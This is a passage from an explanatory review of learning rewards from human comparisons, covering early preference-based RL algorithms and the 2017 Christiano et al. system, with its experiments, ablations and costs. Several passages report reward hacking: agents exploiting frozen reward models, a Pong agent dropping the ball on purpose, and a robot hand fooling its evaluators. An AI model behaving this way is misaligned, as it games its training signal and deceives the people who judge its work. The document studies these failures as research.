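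The first treatment has a 0.7 chance of a large tumour or better, compared with 0.5 for the second. The chances of high toxicity or better are 0.7 and 0.2, and the chances of the best outcome are 0.5 and 0.1. The first treatment has the higher chance in all three cases, so it wins without anyone having to decide whether a large tumour is worse than high toxicity. Often neither policy wins, and then there is no single best one. In the experiment, the researchers used a simpler rule. They ran ten pairs of roll-outs for each pair of doses and counted a preference only if one dose won significantly more often.

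The researchers trained the algorithm on 1,000 simulated patients and tested it on 200 new ones. Its policy had a significantly lower death rate than any of the four constant doses or a random dose. They did not compare it with the earlier policy trained on the −60 reward, so the experiment shows that an algorithm can learn without such numbers, but not that doing so leads to better treatment.

### Choosing the next question

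Every comparison takes a person's time, so the algorithm should select the pairs whose comparison will be most useful. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) built their next algorithm, *APRIL*, around this selection. The judge now compares each new behaviour only with the best so far, giving one yes-or-no answer per demonstration.

Many different value functions fit a handful of answers, so APRIL looks for the candidate that gives the winner of the next comparison the highest expected value. Suppose two value functions remain and are equally likely, and the best behaviour so far is worth 5 under both. Candidate X is worth 6 under both. Candidate Y is worth 10 under one and 1 under the other. Y has the lower average, 5.5, but if it turns out badly, the judge will reject it and the robot will still have its old behaviour. The expected value of the winner is therefore (10 + 5)/2 = 7.5 for Y and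 6 for X, so APRIL demonstrates Y. The judge's answer also shows which value function is right. In practice there are far too many value functions to average over, so APRIL fits two for each candidate, one as if the judge had preferred it and one as if the judge had not.

Akrour and colleagues tested APRIL on Mountain Car and a version of the chemotherapy task, again with a program as the judge. On both tasks, APRIL needed about 15 comparisons to match inverse reinforcement learning, which started with an expert demonstration and needed two rounds for the chemotherapy task and seven for Mountain Car. These tests did not include a version of APRIL that asked its questions at random. The group tested random questions only on an artificial problem with 1,000 random points, where they became more competitive as the number of dimensions grew. In the chemotherapy task, the simulated judge added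 tumour size to toxicity and preferred the lower total. This reintroduced a trade-off between the two harms, which Fürnkranz and colleagues had taken care to avoid.

In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, also published in 2012, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli of Oregon State University asked the judge to compare much shorter behaviours. Each question showed two clips that began in the same state and usually lasted only ten time steps. In a bicycle-balancing task, the clips ran to 300 steps, still only a few seconds of riding.

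Their algorithm assumes that the judge has a target policy in mind and tends to prefer the clip that is closer to what that policy would have done. Instead of estimating the value of behaviours, it keeps a probability distribution over possible target policies and updates it after each answer. If a policy would differ from the first clip by 1 unit and from the second by 2, the model gives the judge an 84 percent chance of preferring the first. That policy becomes more probable if the judge chooses the first clip and less probable, but still possible, if the judge chooses the second.

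Wilson and colleagues tried two ways of choosing questions. In the simpler one, the algorithm draws two policies from the distribution, runs both from the same state, and asks the judge to compare them only if they behave differently enough. The second method generates a set of possible questions and picks the one whose answer should change the distribution most. It was usually slightly better but took about ten times as much computing time.

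In Mountain Car, the agent learned as much from 50 of these carefully chosen questions as from more than 500 random ones. Random policies often produced nearly identical clips, which made many of the random questions nearly useless. Pole balancing also benefited considerably. In the other two tasks, the bicycle and a two-link robot that swings up into a handstand, the choice of questions made little difference. For the handstand, 25 random questions were enough. Choosing questions carefully therefore seems most useful when random policies all behave in much the same way.

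The two groups disagreed about how much to show the judge. Wilson and colleagues considered short clips easier to assess. The French group replied that the Oregon method needs someone who knows the task well enough to choose interesting starting states, since a clip that begins with the bicycle already falling is uninformative. But it conceded that long demonstrations lead to more errors, and that a judge may like or dislike a whole behaviour because of one small part.

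### Judges who make mistakes

People comparing two behaviours are most likely to make mistakes when the two are about equally good. This happens early in training, when everything the robot does is bad, and again late, when everything is good. APRIL made no allowance for these mistakes. The French group added one in 2013, and *Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014) developed it further.

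The model assumes that the judge always answers correctly if the difference in value between two behaviours is larger than a threshold δ. For a smaller difference z, the chance of a correct answer is ½ + z/(2δ). With a threshold of 1 and a difference of 0.5, the judge is right 75 percent of the time. The algorithm doesn't know the threshold, so it averages over all values from 0 to a maximum M. If M is 1, the chance of a correct answer for a difference of 0.5 is about 92 percent. When an answer contradicts a value function by 0.5, the algorithm multiplies that function's probability by about 0.08 instead of discarding the function, so later answers can restore it.

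Akrour and colleagues set M, their estimate of the judge's competence, by hand and varied it in a simulated grid of 25 squares. The simulated judge made more mistakes when the estimate was too low, even though its actual competence had not changed. They explain that a low estimate makes the algorithm learn slowly from each answer, so it keeps showing poor behaviours that are hard to tell apart, and the judge gets more of them wrong. When the judge was competent, a high estimate led to better demonstrations and fewer mistakes.

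The number of comparisons was 2 for balancing a pole, 15 for the bicycle and 30 for the grid. Much of this difference depends on how the researchers described the behaviours, so a low count is partly a result of the engineer's knowledge of the task. For the pole, they used nine features, one of which measured time spent near the balanced position, so the algorithm had little left to learn. For the grid, they recorded the time spent on each square but not which squares were next to each other, and they blamed this description for the slow learning.

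### Learning without a model of the environment

Most of these algorithms needed a model of the environment, either a simulator or an estimate of how each action changes the state. The 2011 French method did not, but it searched for policies at random, running 70 trial policies before each demonstration. *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann, 2016) replaced this random search with RL on a learned reward.

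Their algorithm fits a reward function to all the comparisons so far, then improves the policy on that reward. It runs the new policy ten times and picks a trajectory with a high predicted reward, which the judge compares with the best so far. When the reward function changes, the algorithm recalculates the rewards for its old trajectories and learns from them again.

A reward function based on a few comparisons is bound to be wrong in places, and a policy that fully exploits it soon stops producing varied behaviour for the judge to compare. Wirth and colleagues therefore limited how far each update could move the policy. Their algorithm multiplies the probability of each action by exp(A/η), where A is the action's advantage over the average and a larger η makes the update smaller. An action with an advantage of 1 becomes more likely relative to an average action by a factor of about 2.7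 if η is 1, but only about 1.1 if η is 10. The algorithm sets η to keep the overall change in the policy below a fixed limit.

The researchers tested the algorithm on four tasks, using about 15 to 40 comparisons for each. On the 25-square grid, it did better than *Programming by Feedback*. On a version of the two-link swinging robot, its median score after 15 rounds was −211, compared with −385 for an earlier method by Wirth and Fürnkranz. Random attempts at that task seldom succeed within the time limit, which leaves a judge nothing to compare, so the researchers ensured that every run had a usable comparison within the first three rounds.

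Wirth and colleagues concluded that random exploration is enough if the updates are cautious, and that elaborate methods of choosing what to try next may be unnecessary. This conclusion and the tenfold saving that Wilson and colleagues found in Mountain Car are both compatible with the view that questions should depend on what the agent has learned, although they seem to conflict. The random questions in Wilson's experiment came from policies that ignored all earlier answers. In Wirth's, the policy improved with each answer, and the algorithm asked about its most promising trajectories.

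### Who made the comparisons

Nearly all the answers in these studies came from computer programs.

| Year | Study | Task | Size of the policy | Comparisons | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Akrour and colleagues | Robot in a maze | 121 weights | 39 behaviours, fully ranked | Program |
| 2012 | Akrour and colleagues | Mountain Car; chemotherapy | 37 weights; 397 weights | About 15 each | Program |
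| 2012 | Fürnkranz and colleagues | Balancing a pole, five actions | 10 classifiers | Up to 2,000 per round | Program |
| 2012 | Wilson and colleagues | Mountain Car | 16 weights | About 50 | Program |
| 2014 | Akrour and colleagues | Balancing a bicycle | 210 weights | About 15 | Program |
| 2016 | Wirth and colleagues | Balancing a bicycle | 400 reference points | About 25 | Program |

Simulated judges let researchers repeat an experiment many times, and APRIL's results are averages over 101 runs. But these judges compared behaviours using a score or a target policy that the researchers had written down, so the tasks lacked the difficulty that had led both groups to use comparisons. Wilson and colleagues' simulated judge also made its mistakes according to the same formula that the algorithm used to interpret them. The experiments show how few answers can be enough if the answers are good,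 but leave open whether people can give such answers.

A small robot experiment from 2013 provides some evidence on that point. In *Interactive Robot Education*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag trained an e-puck, a small wheeled robot with a low-resolution camera, to drive up to another robot whose lights were on. They reduced the camera image to 16 states and gave the robot five possible movements. After each attempt, a person touched the robot's front sensors if the attempt was better than the best so far and the back sensors if it was worse, then put the robot back at the start.

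In all five runs, the robot had learned to reach its target after five answers. In one run, the judge mistakenly preferred an attempt that had spent less time at the target. The algorithm then assigned the highest value to having nothing in view, and the robot went astray, but it recovered after the next answer. The judges were the researchers, who knew the task and the algorithm. Akrour and colleagues later taught Nao, a humanoid robot 58 centimetres tall, to reach a target posture such as a raised hand. This took 10 comparisons in a version with 13 states and 24 in a version with 20 states, but the paper does not identify the judge.

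Other roboticists asked people for more than a choice between two behaviours. In 2013 Ashesh Jain and colleagues published a method for teaching a robot arm how to move objects, for example at a grocery checkout. As Akrour and colleagues describe it, the person either re-ranks the robot's suggested movements or corrects one of them. Because the person takes over the exploration, the robot is less likely to get stuck with a mediocre movement, but the person has to know what an improvement would look like. In 2015 Andras Kupcsik, David Hsu and Wee Sun Lee used both ratings and comparisons from people to teach a robot to hand over a bottle of water. A good handover depends on how it feels to the person taking the bottle, which is hard to write as a reward function.

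## The 2017 system: a reward model learned from short clips

Earlier experiments with comparisons mostly used small policies and simulated judges. Christiano and colleagues wanted ordinary people to judge while a deep neural network learned to play video games from screen images.

### Three processes that run at once

The system has two neural networks, one for the policy and one for the reward model. Three processes run in parallel without waiting for one another.

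In the first, the agent acts in its environment. At every step the reward model turns the agent's latest observations into a number, which replaces the environment's reward. An RL algorithm then adjusts the policy to collect more of this predicted reward. The predictions change as the reward model improves, so the researchers chose algorithms that had worked with changing rewards in earlier research. They used A2C for video games and TRPO for simulated robots.

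The second process shows a person pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour, side by side. A clip lasts about 1.7 seconds (25 time steps) in the video games and 1.5 seconds in the robotics tasks. The two clips usually begin in different situations. The person uses the arrow keys to answer that the left clip is better, the right clip is better, the two are tied, or "can't tell". The system discards the "can't tell" answers and stores the rest.

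The third process refits the reward model to the answers collected so far and passes the updated model back to the agent. In the video games, it uses only the latest 3,000 answers so that those about the agent's current behaviour carry enough weight.

An untrained reward model would push the agent in an arbitrary direction, so the person first compares clips from a policy that has not learned anything yet. These comparisons provide the first 500 answers in the video games and the first quarter of the answers in the robotics tasks. After that, the questions gradually become less frequent. In the video games, their rate is roughly proportional to 5/(T + 5), where T is the number of frames so far in millions. The person answers half as many questions per frame after 5 million frames as at the start, and a tenth as many after 45 million. This schedule gives the agent a usable reward early but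 saves some answers for situations it reaches only once it plays well.

### From answers to rewards

The reward model gives each time step a number, and a clip's total R is the sum of these numbers, without discounting. To predict a person's choice, the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model with exp(R) as the strength of a clip:

P(first clip preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Suppose the predicted rewards add up to 2 for the first clip and 1 for the second. The strengths are e² ≈ 7.39 and e ≈ 2.72, so the person should prefer the first clip with probability 7.39/10.11, or 73 percent. Totals of 12 and 11 would give the same result, because only the difference between the totals matters.

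When the difference is large, this formula gives the wrong choice almost no probability, but people sometimes press the wrong key even when the right answer is obvious. The researchers therefore assumed that 10 percent of answers are random, split evenly between the two clips. The adjusted probability is 0.9 × P + 0.05, which lowers the 73 percent to about 71. The assumption was reasonable, since *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), a direct follow-up from DeepMind and OpenAI, found mistakes in 5 to 10 percent of human answers.

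Training then adjusts the reward model to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the model gave a high probability to the answers people actually chose:

loss = −Σ [μ₁ × log P(first preferred) + μ₂ × log P(second preferred)]

The sum runs over all stored answers. If the person chose the first clip, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0; if they chose the second, the values are reversed; for a tie, both are ½. In the example, with the adjusted probability of 71 percent, choosing the first clip adds 0.35 to the loss and choosing the second adds 1.23. The adjustment also limits the effect of a mistaken answer. If the totals were 10 and 0 and the person pressed the wrong key, the unadjusted formula would add 10 to the loss and change the model substantially. With the adjustment, the mistake adds only 3 and hardly changes the model.

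A person's choice between two clips doesn't show which moment decided it, so training raises the predicted reward of the whole preferred clip and lowers that of the other. For example, a person comparing two clips of Pong, a simple table tennis game, might prefer the one where the agent returns the ball and scores to the one where it returns the ball and then misses the next shot. Both clips include the return, so the changes to its predicted reward roughly cancel out, while the predicted reward for scoring rises and that for missing falls. From thousands of these comparisons, the model can learn to predict rewards for single moments.

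### Choosing questions, scaling rewards and removing episode endings

The researchers trained three reward models and averaged their predictions. Each model learned from its own random sample of the answers, in which some answers appeared several times and others not at all, so the models' predictions differed most where the answers left the reward uncertain.

The system used these differences to choose its questions. It drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed, had all three models predict the person's answer to each, and showed the person the pairs on which the predictions varied most. Suppose the models give the first clip a 90, 50 and 10 percent chance of being preferred in one pair, and a 55, 50 and 45 percent chance in another. At least one model is badly wrong about the first pair, and the person's answer helps to show which. The models agree that the clips in the second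 pair are about equally good, so an answer would do little to improve them. According to *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026), this is still the most common way to select questions by uncertainty.

Comparisons leave the zero point of the reward undetermined. Because the two clips are equally long, adding 5 to the reward at every time step would not change any prediction. The system shifts the rewards to an average of zero and rescales them to a standard deviation of 1 for the robots and 0.05 for the video games. This step is easy to get wrong. In *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, Rahtz (2018) describes rebuilding the system as a side project. Training failed for a couple of months because of errors in normalising the rewards and the images, even though the reward model predicted the answers to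 the comparisons well.

The zero point also matters when the agent can end an episode (one attempt at the task). If an episode ends when a robot falls over, a reward of +1 per step teaches the robot to stay upright, while −1 per step teaches it to fall at once. A reward model that only got the sign right could therefore appear to have learned the task. The developers of *imitation*, a software library for learning rewards and copying demonstrations, warn that the right sign alone is enough to solve some popular test tasks, including Mountain Car.

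Christiano and colleagues therefore removed these endings. The episode continued after a robot fell over, and the true reward included a penalty for falling, which the agent had to learn from the answers. In the video games, the agent received no signal when it lost a life or when the game restarted, so play became one continuous episode. The researchers also blacked out the score, the enemy count in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro.

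These changes made the tests fairer but also harder. In Seaquest, a submarine has to surface for air. Ibarz and colleagues, who also removed the endings, found that their agents never learned to surface. Running out of air brought only a small penalty, and staying under water gave an agent more time to shoot enemies.

### Simulated robots

The first experiments used eight tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In two, the agent balanced a single or double pendulum on a cart, and in a third it moved an arm towards a target. In the other five, it moved a simulated body: a one-legged hopper, a walker, a swimmer, a cheetah or an ant. Each task came with a reward function, which the researchers hid from the agent and used only to measure its performance. They first removed the penalties for using too much force, because a person watching a clip can't see force.

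"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" compared three sources of reward. In the main test, people answered 700 questions per task. In the second, a program answered 350, 700 or 1,400 questions, always picking the clip with the higher true reward. In the third, the agent trained on the true reward in the usual way.

Most of the judges were contractors who knew neither the tasks nor the algorithm. They took three to five seconds to compare each pair of clips. The instructions told them to select the clip "in which better things happen" and explained what this meant for each task. For the hopper, the better clip was the one in which the robot's centre moved further to the right, with height as the tiebreaker. For the arm, staying at a middling distance from the target throughout was better than being close for part of the clip and far away for the rest.

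The contractors were therefore applying a goal that the researchers had already put into words. The experiments show that non-experts can communicate such a goal to a machine without writing a formula. This is useful because the sentence about the hopper is much easier to write than a reward function for a new robot. The experiments do not test the harder case in which nobody can say what makes one clip better than another.

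With 700 labels, the system nearly matched ordinary RL on all eight tasks, although its progress was less steady. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, except on the ant task, where they did clearly better. The researchers had asked the contractors to prefer clips in which the ant stood upright, and this guidance worked better than the bonus for staying upright in the ant's standard reward function.

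However, each curve for human feedback comes from a single run, while the other curves average five. One of the researchers labelled the arm and cheetah tasks because time was short, and a contractor labelling the hopper task departed from the usual schedule, which made progress irregular. Single runs are weak evidence in deep RL. When Rahtz repeated a successful run on a very simple task, moving a dot to the middle of a square, the same settings worked in only one of three attempts. The robotics results are good evidence that the method can work with human judges, but they don't reliably show exactly how human and simulated labels compare.

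More surprisingly, 1,400 simulated labels gave slightly better results than the true reward. One of the conference's reviewers objected that this should not happen, since the simulated answers contain only part of the information in the reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward is better shaped, because the model also gives credit to behaviour that usually leads to a high reward. Rahtz later saw signs of this in Pong, reporting in the notes to the code that a reward model trained on simulated answers seemed to give a small reward each time the agent hit the ball, although the game only awards points for winning a rally. The conference version of the 2017 paper adds two other explanations, the scale of the rewards and a setting that encourages exploration. The reviewer found the explanation based on a smoother reward unsatisfying and asked for a more rigorous analysis.

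### Atari games

The second set of experiments used seven games for the Atari 2600, a games console from the 1970s. The agent saw only the screen images. Contractors first played each game for five minutes, because short clips often don't show what a game is about, and then answered 5,500 questions. Again, each human result comes from a single run. The results for simulated labels and for the true reward are averages over three runs.

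The system had more trouble with Atari games than with the robots. With simulated labels, it matched or came close to ordinary RL on BeamRider and Pong. It learned more slowly on Seaquest and Qbert but eventually came near that level, and on Space Invaders and Breakout it improved considerably without catching up. On most games, human labels did as well as the same number of simulated labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40 percent fewer simulated labels. The researchers suspected that human labels fell short because contractors made mistakes, disagreed with others working on the same run, and labeled at an uneven pace, which concentrated the labels on a few stages of the game.

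Part of the shortfall came from the RL algorithm. Ibarz and colleagues repeated six of the games with DQN, which learns the value of each action, instead of A2C. The table gives their comparison of the scores, all with simulated labels.

| Game | A2C, 3,300 labels | A2C, 5,500 labels | DQN, 3,400 labels | DQN, 6,800 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 10,000 | 10,000 | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| Breakout | 20 | 20 | 40 | 100 |
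| Enduro | 0 | 0 | 1,400 | 1,600 |
| Pong | 20 | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| Qbert | 5,000 | 13,000 | 7,800 | 5,800 |
| Seaquest | 800 | 1,200 | 800 | 1,000 |

DQN did far better on Enduro and Breakout, and A2C on BeamRider. The two studies also differed in other ways, such as the use of several reward models, but the gaps are large enough to suggest that a low score is often weak evidence about the labels. More labels did not reliably improve scores.

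Qbert was the clearest failure with human judges. The player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colours while avoiding enemies. With human labels, the agent never learned to get past the first level. With the simulated judge, it scored 13,000 points, so the networks and the RL algorithm could cope with the game, and the problem probably lay in the human answers. The researchers thought short clips of Qbert might be too confusing to judge. In their announcement, Leike and colleagues wrote that in a couple of games, such as Qbert and Breakout, the system "failed to work at all".

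In the racing game Enduro, human feedback worked better than simulated feedback. The player scores by overtaking other cars, which an agent acting at random rarely does. The simulated judge therefore had almost nothing to reward, and the agent scored 0. The contractors rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and their agent did better than one trained on the true score with the same algorithm, A2C. However, its results were only comparable to those of DQN, which can learn Enduro from the true score, so the human feedback made up for a weakness in A2C.

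People's habit of rewarding progress can also backfire. In the experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, contractors judging Pong and Breakout cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The agent sometimes dropped the ball on purpose because the restart offered an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game about exploring rooms full of traps, contractors marked down clips in which the character died, although the game's score doesn't penalise death, and the agent became passive. Another reviewer of the 2017 paper had asked how closely the learned reward matched the true one. When Ibarz and colleagues compared the two, the match was usually good with simulated labels, particularly over long stretches of play, but with human labels it was poor in these three games.

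### Goals without a score

All these tests used tasks that already had a reward function, so the researchers also taught three behaviours that had none. They gave the feedback themselves and kept the same settings. One behaviour was the backflip, which the hopper learned to land upright and repeat after 900 answers. Another was moving forward on one leg, which the simulated cheetah learned after 800 answers, given in under an hour.

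The third behaviour was to drive level with the other cars in Enduro instead of overtaking them. Training took about 1,300 answers and 4 million frames. The agent stayed almost exactly level for much of the time, but changes in the background, such as the weather, disrupted this. Rahtz repeated the experiment in about two and a half hours, using a version of the game with constant weather. By the end, Rahtz had given answers about almost every position a car could have on the track. The reward model may have memorised those answers, so success in this simple setting does not show that it can generalise. Christiano and colleagues judged all three behaviours by eye because there was no score for them.

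### What happened when the researchers removed parts of the system

To find out which parts mattered, the researchers removed or changed them one at a time, using simulated labels.

The most instructive change was to collect all the labels at the start, so that the reward model learned only from clips of an untrained agent and stayed the same for the rest of training. Performance was poor. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to endless, repetitive rallies.

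A likely explanation is that an untrained Pong player loses nearly every point. Its clips show many misses and hardly any scores, so the reward model can learn that missing is bad but not that scoring is good. As the agent improves, it reaches situations that the person's answers don't cover. Leike and colleagues explain that the model's reward predictions there are guesses and may be too high, and the agent learns to collect that reward. If the person is still answering questions, they soon see clips of the endless rally and prefer clips in which the agent scores.

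Good labels from a whole training run do not remove the problem. Ibarz and colleagues took reward models from successful runs, stopped updating them and trained new agents on them from scratch. A finished reward model should have made the task easier, but the new agents did not do significantly better than the original ones in any of the nine games. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye they did much worse. Their predicted reward rose while their game score fell sharply, because they had found loopholes that the original agents had not exploited. The researchers saw lasting reward hacking only when the feedback had stopped. But even continuous feedback only corrects faults that a person can see, and in another test a robot hand learned to fool its evaluators.

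Choosing questions by how much the reward models disagreed turned out to matter much less. Christiano and colleagues called this method crude and found that it did worse than random choice on some tasks. Ibarz and colleagues saw no improvement over random choice and dropped the method, which also slowed training. Rahtz was also more likely to succeed with random clips, and wondered whether the method selected too many clips of strange situations and too few of common ones, or whether three reward models give a bad estimate of uncertainty.

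Newer work has not settled whether selecting pairs by uncertainty is worthwhile. In *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) still choose pairs at random, because selecting them by uncertainty brought only a modest gain. Zhou and Biyik think the solution is to estimate uncertainty better. Their method tracks a range of plausible reward models with little computation, and on simulated control tasks it learned from the answers at least as efficiently as four established methods. In the 2017 system, unlike in the experiments by Wilson and colleagues, even a random clip shows what the agent has recently learned to do, so careful selection may have helped less.

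The researchers also tried training the reward model on scores instead of comparisons. A program reported each clip's exact true reward, and the model learned to predict that number. On the robotics tasks this worked much worse than comparisons, even though the scores were perfectly consistent, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that they were hard to fit. On the Atari games, where the system reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither method was consistently better. Comparisons lose some information. Ibarz and colleagues point out that a clip worth 10 loses to a clip worth 11 in the same way as to one worth 100, so the model learns the size of the gap only if it also sees clips in between.

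Another test on the robots shortened each clip to a single time step. With clips this short, the system would have needed many more comparisons to do equally well. Longer clips gave the reward model more information per comparison but less per frame. They also took longer to judge, though not in proportion to their length, because people needed a moment to understand even the shortest clip. In early trials, clips shorter than a second or two saved hardly any time. The researchers chose the shortest clips for which judging time had begun to rise steadily with length.

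Rahtz's version suggests that several other parts are refinements. It used a single reward model, asked questions at a constant rate, made no allowance for random answers and had only one of the original safeguards against overfitting. It still learned Pong from simulated answers and the new Enduro behaviour from human ones, though Rahtz tried no other Atari games. *gathering human feedback* introduces OpenAI's own open-source package, RL-Teacher, which includes a reward model, an example agent and a web page for comparing clips.

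### What the feedback cost

Christiano and colleagues estimated the cost of training an agent on one Atari game. A rented machine with 16 processors and one graphics card cost about $700 a month, and training took about a day, so computing cost roughly $25. Five thousand labels took about five hours of work, which came to $36 at the US minimum wage.

They concluded that further reductions in the number of labels were already bringing diminishing returns. On these figures, a method that needed half the labels would save $18 out of $61, or 30 percent, and any extra computing it required would reduce that saving. The conclusion depends on cheap labour and on tasks that anyone can judge after five minutes of practice. The labour estimate is also a little low. At the 750 labels an hour that Ibarz and colleagues assumed, 5,000 labels would cost about $48. The estimate also excludes failed attempts.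 Rahtz spent about $850 on computing over eight months, mostly on runs to find mistakes or to check that a result was not luck.

The researchers estimated that their method reduced human effort roughly a thousandfold compared with judging everything the agent does. In the Atari experiments, people compared 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips, which cover at most 275,000 of the 50 million time steps, or 0.55 percent. This reduced the amount they had to watch by closer to two hundredfold, although they gave only one answer for about every 9,000 steps.

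The conference version of the paper does not include the cost comparison. Some of the collaborators also seemed less satisfied than others with the number of labels. In DeepMind's announcement, Leike and colleagues wrote that people might still have to review several thousand pairs of clips, and that this number had to fall before the method could solve real-world problems.

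## What the 2017 paper inherited and what was new

Christiano and colleagues presented their system at a conference in December 2017. In the same month, *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) reviewed the academic work on learning from comparisons and included the new system. The survey joined the French and German lines of research, because Riad Akrour had by then moved to Darmstadt, where Christian Wirth and Johannes Fürnkranz worked. Wirth and colleagues submitted the survey in December 2016, about six months before the Christiano paper first appeared, and must have added that paper when they revised the survey in November 2017. That may be why some of the survey's general statements do not fit the new system. Its classification is still the best basis for judging what was new, although Wirth and colleagues had built several of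 the systems themselves.

### Four problems with written rewards

The survey by Wirth and colleagues opens with four reasons why reward functions are hard to write. The first is reward hacking. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner rewarded when its camera sees no dirt may cover the dirt instead of removing it. For this point the survey cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and others. So by 2017 academic researchers were borrowing an argument from safety research.

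The other three reasons come from the practice of RL. First, designers use the same numbers to define the goal and to guide the agent towards it, and find it hard to balance the two. Second, some outcomes, such as a patient's death, call for an infinitely negative reward, which standard algorithms cannot handle. If every treatment carries some risk of death, they all have an expected value of minus infinity and the algorithm cannot rank them. Designers therefore pick an arbitrary finite number, like the −60 in the chemotherapy study. Third, a reward that combines several aims needs a weight for each, and designers who do not know the right weights have to try several sets and look at the resulting behaviour.

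Reward hacking comes first in the list but plays little part in the rest of the survey. Wirth and colleagues attribute the popularity of preference-based methods to reward shaping, feedback without numbers and less need for expert knowledge. They do not claim that comparisons prevent reward hacking, and Ibarz and colleagues later found agents exploiting reward models learned from comparisons.

### A common description of the task

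The standard mathematical description of an RL task is the Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Wirth and colleagues define a preference-based version with six parts: the states S, the actions A, the probability μ of starting in each state, the probability δ of each move from one state to another, the discount factor γ, and ρ, which replaces the reward function. For any two trajectories, ρ is the probability that the judge prefers the first. The algorithm has no direct access to ρ and receives only a list of the judge's answers, some of which may be mistakes.

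The aim is a policy likely to produce the preferred trajectories and unlikely to produce the rejected ones. In the five-square corridor from the background section, suppose the robot always starts on square 2 and the judge prefers the direct walk to the detour that first steps left. A policy that steps right 80 percent of the time produces the direct walk with probability 0.8³ ≈ 0.51 and the detour with probability 0.2 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.08, a difference of 0.43. Choosing at random gives a difference of 0.09, and always stepping right gives the maximum of 1.

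When there are many answers, satisfying one can mean violating another, so the general problem is to minimise a weighted sum of violations. All the methods in the survey gave every answer the same weight. Wirth and colleagues point out that giving more weight to comparisons involving dangerous trajectories could teach a robot to avoid damaging itself or its surroundings, but nobody had tried this.

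Algorithms can learn three different things from the answers:

- **A policy.** Wilson and colleagues took this route with their distribution over possible target policies. Their method needs a measure of the distance between two trajectories, which is hard to define for many tasks. Róbert Busa-Fekete and colleagues avoided this by having the judge's answers rank whole policies, but they needed fresh answers for every new pair of policies.
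- **A preference relation.** The model predicts which of two actions the judge would prefer in a given state, as in the German group's method from 2011.
- **A utility function.** The model gives each behaviour a number, so the algorithm can evaluate new behaviour without asking anyone. If the numbers are wrong, however, the policy learns from the errors too.

A utility function can score a whole trajectory, the long-term prospects of a state, or a single step. A single-step utility works like an ordinary reward, so any RL algorithm can use it. It doesn't depend on how the environment responds to actions, so it is often simpler to learn and easier to transfer to another environment. But it assumes that the judge's opinion of a step depends only on the model's input at that step. This assumption fails when, for example, a person marks a clip down because the agent keeps repeating itself.

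### Where the 2017 system fits

Eleven of the fifteen entries in the survey's overview of algorithms learn a utility function, including the 2017 system. It gives each step a reward and adds the rewards up, as Wirth and colleagues' 2016 algorithm did.

The two systems also share part of their mathematics. Dividing the top and bottom of the Bradley-Terry formula by exp(R₁) turns it into

P(first clip preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

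where d is the first clip's total reward minus the second's. This S-shaped curve is called a sigmoid. The 2016 algorithm used the same curve for a small part of its formula. With n comparisons, the sigmoid had a weight of 1/n, and the remaining weight went to a term that is 1 if the model ranks the two trajectories correctly and 0 if it does not.

Suppose there are 20 comparisons and the preferred trajectory leads by 1 point. The 2016 formula gives the judge's answer a probability of 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.73, or about 99 percent, while the 2017 formula gives it 73 percent. If the preferred trajectory trails by 1 point, the probabilities are about 1 percent and 27 percent. The 2016 formula therefore gave ranking another pair correctly priority over widening any lead. But its main term jumps from 0 to 1 and is flat everywhere else, so it has no slope that could be used to train a neural network,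 and Wirth and colleagues had to search for good weights by random sampling. The 2017 formula changes smoothly, so a deep network can learn from it by small adjustments.

In the survey, Wirth and colleagues praise the 2017 system because its deep network "greatly improves on the scalability of the learning process", but they criticize it for needing many preferences. They report that leading methods needed 5 to 40 preferences on the field's usual test tasks, while the 2017 system needed "several hundred". Several hundred is correct for the simulated robots, which learned from 700 human answers per task, but the Atari agents learned from 5,500.

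These numbers are hard to compare because the older methods also received knowledge from an engineer, such as the features that let Akrour and colleagues balance a pole after 2 comparisons. Christiano and colleagues included a pendulum on a cart because it was about as complex as the tasks in earlier work, and used as many human answers for it as for their other robots. They never tried fewer than 350 answers, human or simulated, so their experiments do not show how few such a simple task needs. Wirth and colleagues write that existing methods required either many preferences or well-designed features, and that designing features takes expertise, "if possible at all".

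The largest number of preferences in the survey comes from an academic project by Wirth and Fürnkranz, who trained a chess program on databases of professional games. Annotators had marked moves and positions in these games with the symbols described earlier. The project's best results used 2.12 million preferences derived from these annotations and came close to a near-optimal handwritten evaluation function. The project used human judgement on a far larger scale than the 2017 paper did, but its program described a position with only 15 features, already knew the rules of chess, and relied on an existing archive of expert opinions, which few tasks have.

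### Feature by feature

The table compares the 2017 system with its main predecessors. "Inherited" means an earlier system already had the feature in much the same form, and "adapted" means Christiano and colleagues changed it to suit deep networks or larger tasks.

| Feature | TAMER, 2008–2009 | Akrour and colleagues, 2012–2014 | Wilson and colleagues, 2012 | Wirth and colleagues, 2016 | Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Status |
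|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of feedback | Approval or disapproval | Comparison with the best so far | Comparison of two clips | Comparison with the best so far | Comparison of two clips | Inherited |
| Behaviour judged | The last few actions | Whole trajectory | Clip, usually 10 steps; both start in the same state | Whole trajectory; all start in the same state | Clip of 1–2 seconds; different starting states | Adapted |
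| Reward model | Weighted sum that predicts approval | Weighted sum of features | None; distribution over policies | Weighted sum of features | Three deep networks | New |
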